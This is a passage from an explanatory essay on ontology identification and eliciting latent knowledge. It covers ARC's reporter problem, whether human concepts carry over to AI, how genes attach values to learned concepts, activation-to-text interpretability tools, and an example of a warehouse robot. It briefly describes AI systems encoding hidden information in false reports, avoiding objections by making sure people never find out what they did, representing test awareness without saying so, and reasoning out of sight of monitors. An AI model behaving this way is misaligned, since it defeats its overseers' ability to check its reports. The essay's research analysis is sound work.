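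But the translator gets longer as the predictor uses more internal categories that bear on where the diamond is, while a description of how people interpret footage stays the same length however the predictor works. For illustration, suppose that description takes a million bits and the translator needs 20 bits per relevant category. The translator is then much shorter with 10,000 categories, at 200,000 bits, but much longer with a million, at 20 million bits. The two are equal at 50,000 categories, so the wrong reporter can be the simpler one when the predictor is large and has an unfamiliar ontology.

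A predictor that represents everything as atoms would be an example, though Christiano and colleagues don't think that very likely. A predictor might also use categories coarser than people's, such as laws about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than people's and may not look like categories.

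A model that predicts text might get the simulator even more easily. Llama-3-70B-Instruct already has a mechanism for working out what Carla believes is in the cup, and a reporter could reuse it to work out what someone watching the footage believes.

Penalizing computing time looks more promising than penalizing complexity. The predictor has already located the diamond, so the translator may only have to look up the result, while the simulator has to interpret the footage from scratch. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule this approach out. However, the simulator needs little computing time if the training footage is easy to interpret, and looking things up in a predictor with 10 trillion variables may take a lot.

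In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published Christiano and colleagues' work, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. In one winning proposal, a thief repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, each time taking half as long as the time before. Suppose the camera catches every attempt except the tenth, which takes about two thousandths of a second. The translator's answer is that the diamond is gone on all ten attempts. The simulator's answer is the same for the first nine, but on the tenth it changes to say that the diamond is safe. Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activity has barely changed.

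The center objects that a predictor might store facts in something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change the predictor's activity only slightly but reverse the meaning, so an accurate translator's answers would also change abruptly.

These failures are all hypothetical. The center wanted a method that works for any predictor that training might produce, so it rejected any method that failed on even one predictor it could describe. Someone who thinks real predictors mostly use human-like categories can accept every counterexample and still expect ordinary training to produce a translator. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in getting a model to report the information it has learned.

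### Would full automation prove too much?

There is also an argument that nobody could build a fully automatic method with a certain guarantee. The method would take a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labelled, and produce a reporter. The guarantee would be that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled.

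Engineers could then add the new case to the labelled set, train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and run the method again. Since no reporter ever outputs a wrong "yes", the labels stay correct as the set grows. If the engineers can always find a predictor that has learned something useful about the remaining cases, they can repeat this until they have labelled every case.

A few thousand labels would then settle even the cases where people haven't decided what their words mean. Imagine an operation that turns every molecule in a dog's body into its mirror image. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. Its owner would not want the system to classify this dog as healthy and go ahead with the operation. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored. The two cases differ because people want different things from dogs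 and diamonds, and the labels contained no information about that. Unless the method can get information about human values from nowhere, it can't exist.

Stopping the method when a case gets too strange would not obviously help. Moving the dog a metre to the left is also a geometric transformation, and deciding which transformations are too strange would require information about what people value in a dog.

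One reply is that a category can be useful without settling every case. Engineers can keep people out of volcanoes without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. Similarly, a reporter could answer "unclear" for the mirrored dog, and a planner could look for plans where the answer is a clear "yes".

A method that keeps improving forever also may never handle every case. For example, a program that judges whether essays of up to 100,000 characters are about astrology could learn, in each round, to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would solve new cases forever without learning to judge any new kind of essay.

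Another objection is that the guarantee is unrealistic. If each round is 99% reliable and later rounds build on earlier ones, the chance that 100 rounds all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A sensible method would give its own guesses less weight than the original labels, and its confidence would fall as it moved away from them. Defenders of the argument answer that several predictors with different sensors could be used to check one another. That helps only if they make different mistakes, and predictors trained on the same labels may well make the same ones.

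No one has proved the argument, and it depends heavily on the assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found. It still supports a narrower claim, that a finite set of easy labels can't guarantee the right answer in every new case unless the method also assumes something about which categories people are likely to mean. People evidently make such assumptions about one another, which is how a child can learn "avocado" from a few avocados. The argument's defenders also accept that researchers might find human categories in a model by studying it piece by piece.

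### Will human concepts carry over?

How often the simulator would win depends on how much an advanced system's ontology differs from people's. Wentworth expects a large overlap, partly because a good predictor can't avoid representing natural latents, which capture what separate parts of the world share. A predictor also has to predict people, whose categories affect what they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, wrote in 2022 that an advanced system won't build its thoughts from human concepts at all. On this view, human concepts suit the limits of human brains, and a system without those limits has little use for them.

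The disagreement is clearer in an extreme thought experiment about a system that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. Nobody could run such a system, but it is a useful example of an ontology that has no human categories. Engineers want it to do only what a wise philosopher would approve of, so they train it to predict the philosopher's verdicts until it gets every one right.

An optimist can point out that the system has had to extract the philosopher's words from the simulation of quantum fields many thousands of times. Whatever its ontology, it has become very good at working out people's opinions from that simulation. For example, it can correctly answer whether people would call a certain organization a company.

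A sceptic will accept that this works while the philosopher is in the room, but ask what the system predicts after she leaves. It may have learned to predict her opinions, the sound waves in one corner of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that held her verdicts. These all gave the same answers during training. Afterwards, the memory holds something else, and a system guided by its contents will pursue something that nobody wants.

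A person can't review everything that a widely used system does, so the optimist can't rely on somebody always being present. Having the system simulate the philosopher when she is away would require specifying which part of the quantum fields she is, which is the ontology identification problem again.

A capable system could answer questions about human categories, as the optimist argues, and yet have a goal that doesn't refer to those answers, as the sceptic argues. Overlap between the ontologies still matters, because a system that already has a compact variable for the philosopher's opinion could easily learn to use it. For the quantum simulator, her opinion is no simpler a target than the contents of the memory.

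Even a faithful translation into human terms would leave things out. If people had no concept of bacteria, the translation could include Alice's cough but not its cause. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, because things people have no words for mostly harm them through effects they can describe, such as coughing.

### How people come to care about learned categories

A similar problem arises in human development. Adults worry about their savings, but no baby is born with a concept of savings, and which neurons come to represent it depends on experience. The genes therefore can't contain an instruction to connect those particular neurons to fear.

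In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome can't directly specify most human values, because it would have to locate concepts like "being lied to" in a neural network that doesn't exist yet. It can build in a reaction to sugar on the tongue, because that signal always arrives by the same nerves, and it can specify the brain's learning rules. Turner argued that concern for anything more abstract has to develop from these during life. If Turner is right, people show that a mind can come to care about a learned category without anyone locating it first.

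Turner has proposed a similar way to train an AI that makes diamonds. Engineers would let the AI learn about the world until it had a concept of diamonds, then reward it for reaching them, so that the reward strengthened decisions that used the concept. This relies on the AI's concept being close enough to the human one, and on the reward not strengthening decisions based on something else that was present at the same time, such as a glint of light.

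The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that human values are heritable. Twin studies find that genes influence even political and religious attitudes, so the genome must affect abstract values. But genes could do this by making some people more fearful or more curious, without locating a learned concept such as taxation in the brain.

Learned categories also don't form in random parts of the brain. Most people who can read process written words in roughly the same part of the left hemisphere, although writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for it. The genome could therefore encode the approximate location of some kinds of learned category, but that is far less specific than encoding which neurons represent savings.

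Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a way for the genome to label learned concepts without locating them in the brain. In his account, the brainstem and hypothalamus contain crude innate detectors, while the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. Suppose one detector responds to small things that scuttle. Whenever it fires, a learning rule strengthens the link between the innate reaction and whatever cortical activity best predicts that firing.

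Suppose the detector fires 100 times during childhood. The learned concept "spider" is active during 80 of those firings and at 20 other times, so the detector fires 80% of the time when "spider" is active. "Kitchen" is active during 50 of the firings but also at 9,950 other times, so the detector fires only 0.5% of the time when "kitchen" is active. The reaction so becomes linked to "spider". Later, the word alone can make someone shudder, although the detector has never responded to words.

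Byrnes suggests that something similar happens with people. Innate detectors for faces, voices and human movement would label the learned concept of a person, and social feelings could then attach to that concept even when nobody is in sight. Newborns' preference for faces and the program that learned to recognize hands from "mover" events both fit this account.

However, the learning rule optimizes for predicting the detector's output, and the category that does this best is "things that set off the detector", which includes clockwork toys. This is the same problem as the human simulator, with a brainstem in place of the person watching the footage. Byrnes's account partly addresses it, because the innate system corrects the prediction only when it has evidence of its own and otherwise accepts it. Thinking about an absent spider therefore doesn't count as a false alarm, and the reaction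 doesn't fade, but clockwork toys are still mislabeled.

Human brains make mistakes of this kind. People cry over cartoon characters, and some have learned to feel nothing for whole groups of real people. An AI system that came to care about people only as reliably as humans do would sometimes fail to care about some of them.

### Reading activity as text

Engineers have a great advantage over the genome because they can examine a model after it has learned. Probes are still the simplest tool, but *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* lists among their limitations that they detect correlations rather than causal variables and need carefully chosen data. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for.

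Newer tools avoid that last problem by turning a model's activity into words. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team, estimates which concepts a language model represents partway through its processing. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes in the activity would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activity and discarding groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps the model used in its reasoning, though they present this as an early result.

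*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together to produce whole descriptions. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description in ordinary language. The other is trained to reproduce the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close. If the user is a nurse and this affects the numbers, leaving it out of the description will usually make the reproduction worse, so such facts tend to be included without anyone labelling examples.

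When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the descriptions did better than those without them.

The design is close to a popular entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest. That entry would reward a reporter if a second AI could use its answers to guess the predictor's activity. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could give false answers whose wording encoded information about that activity. The reporter could also invent details that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon, and use those as the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their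 training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested.

Ontology identification faces two further problems. First, a description can leave out an important fact with little penalty if that fact affects few of the numbers, as with the child who covers five patches of a video frame. Second, a tool that writes in human language will use human words even where the model's categories don't match them. If a model has one category that covers both "alive" and "active", the description will probably contain one of those words, and the reader won't see the mismatch.

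In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team no longer puts most of its effort into a complete account of how models work, which has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team from full reverse-engineering towards practical problems.

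The need for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't show that the models' concepts are becoming less human, because a model could use the same concepts whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

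### Matching the method to the category

The appropriate method depends on what the model has learned. If a category is convergent, meaning the model has learned nearly the same one people use, a few examples may be enough to train a simple probe, because the probe only has to find a boundary the model already has. Researchers can check this by training the probe on one kind of case, such as people walking, and testing it on others, such as people in wheelchairs.

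If the probe needs thousands of examples and still fails on new kinds of cases, the category may be only partly shared. For example, a model with 40 categories of rabbit needs a translation that merges them, and a model with a single category for "alive" and "active" needs other information to separate the two. Variables that both ontologies share can help. If the model represents breathing separately from movement, a translator could use breathing to tell a sleeping animal from a stuffed one. The most useful labels then come from cases where the two ontologies disagree, so researchers have to look for those cases.

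If the model lacks the category, a probe will fail or, worse, will rely on a combination of other features that correlate with the labels. More training could add the category, perhaps with a built-in starting bias such as extra weight on errors about faces. Such a bias suits categories with a visible cue. A crude detector for "property" is harder to think of, because a stolen bag looks like any other bag.

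For such categories, a goal can refer to human judgement instead, as in "don't take anything if the people concerned would object". The model then needs to predict people's objections but doesn't need its own category of property. However, if the goal refers to what people will say, the system can satisfy it by making sure they never find out what it did. Referring to what they would say if they knew all the facts avoids this, but the system then has to work out the facts and translate them into terms people understand, which takes a direct translator.

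### "Do not injure a person"

A warehouse robot might have the alignment target "do not injure a person" and a planner that relies on a model trained on video and text. This target has at least four components.

| Component | What it has to cover | Likely state in the model | A case that tests the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A solid thing that still exists when out of sight | Mostly shared, but weak for hidden things | A worker kneeling behind a pallet |
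| Person | Any human being, whatever they are doing | Shared in familiar cases | A sleeping worker; a shop mannequin |
| Injury | Harm to someone's body, visible or not | Partly shared | A vaccination; hearing loss from noise |
| Causing | Harm that happens because of what the robot did | Uncertain | A shelf that falls an hour after the robot hits it |

A readout test would probably work well for workers who are standing in view. Injury is harder to test because it is harder to label accurately. Footage of an accident shows someone falling, but it may take an X-ray to show the fracture. If people label clips from the footage alone, they will train the probe to detect whether someone looks hurt. Medical records would give better labels, at least for injuries that somebody noticed.

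To test whether the model uses the category "person", researchers could copy the activity that represents it from a clip of a worker into a clip of a mannequin in the same place. If the model uses the category, it should predict that the mannequin might step aside. The planner needs a separate test, because the category could affect the model's forecasts without affecting the robot's choice of route. If the robot passes just as close to the mannequin after the change, the category isn't affecting its route.

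The boundary test should include people who don't behave like typical agents. A sleeping worker isn't moving or pursuing a goal, so a model that relies on movement may group the worker with the mannequins. A model that learned from stories may make the opposite mistake and treat a character on a screen as a person to protect. People may disagree about whether a bruise from being pulled out of danger counts as an injury.

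Small errors at the boundary matter more when a planner searches. Suppose the robot considers a million routes, 10,000 of which would injure someone, and a probe catches 99.9% of those, missing ten. If passing close to people saves time, those ten may be among the fastest, and the planner will choose one. The same probe would be much more useful as an alarm on routes chosen without regard to it. If 1% of those routes were dangerous, it would miss about one dangerous route in every 100,000 checked.

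The problem of the two reporters also arises with hidden injuries. Suppose one plan involves running a petrol engine in a closed loading bay, where carbon monoxide builds up. The camera shows a worker sitting down, apparently to rest. A direct translator would report that the worker is being poisoned, while a human simulator would report that the worker is taking a break.

For the few-examples test, the choice of examples matters more than their number. A clip of a worker walking down an aisle could fit 1,000 categories, including "adult", "upright figure" and "anything in a yellow vest". Twenty more clips of workers in yellow vests might eliminate none of them. If each new example eliminates half of the remaining categories, ten are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. A child, a seated visitor and a mannequin in a vest would be good choices. This works only if the right category is among the 1,000.

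"Causing" may be the hardest component to convey with examples. Engineers could have the model predict what happens if the robot acts and if it does nothing, and count any extra injury as caused by the robot. That handles the shelf, provided the model can predict an hour ahead. But suppose the robot started a conveyor belt this morning, and the belt is now pulling in someone's sleeve. If the comparison starts now, a robot that does nothing matches the baseline, so it has caused no extra injury. Starting the comparison before the robot switched the belt on gives a better answer, but engineers would have to decide how far back to go, and people often disagree about that when they argue over who was to blame for an accident.
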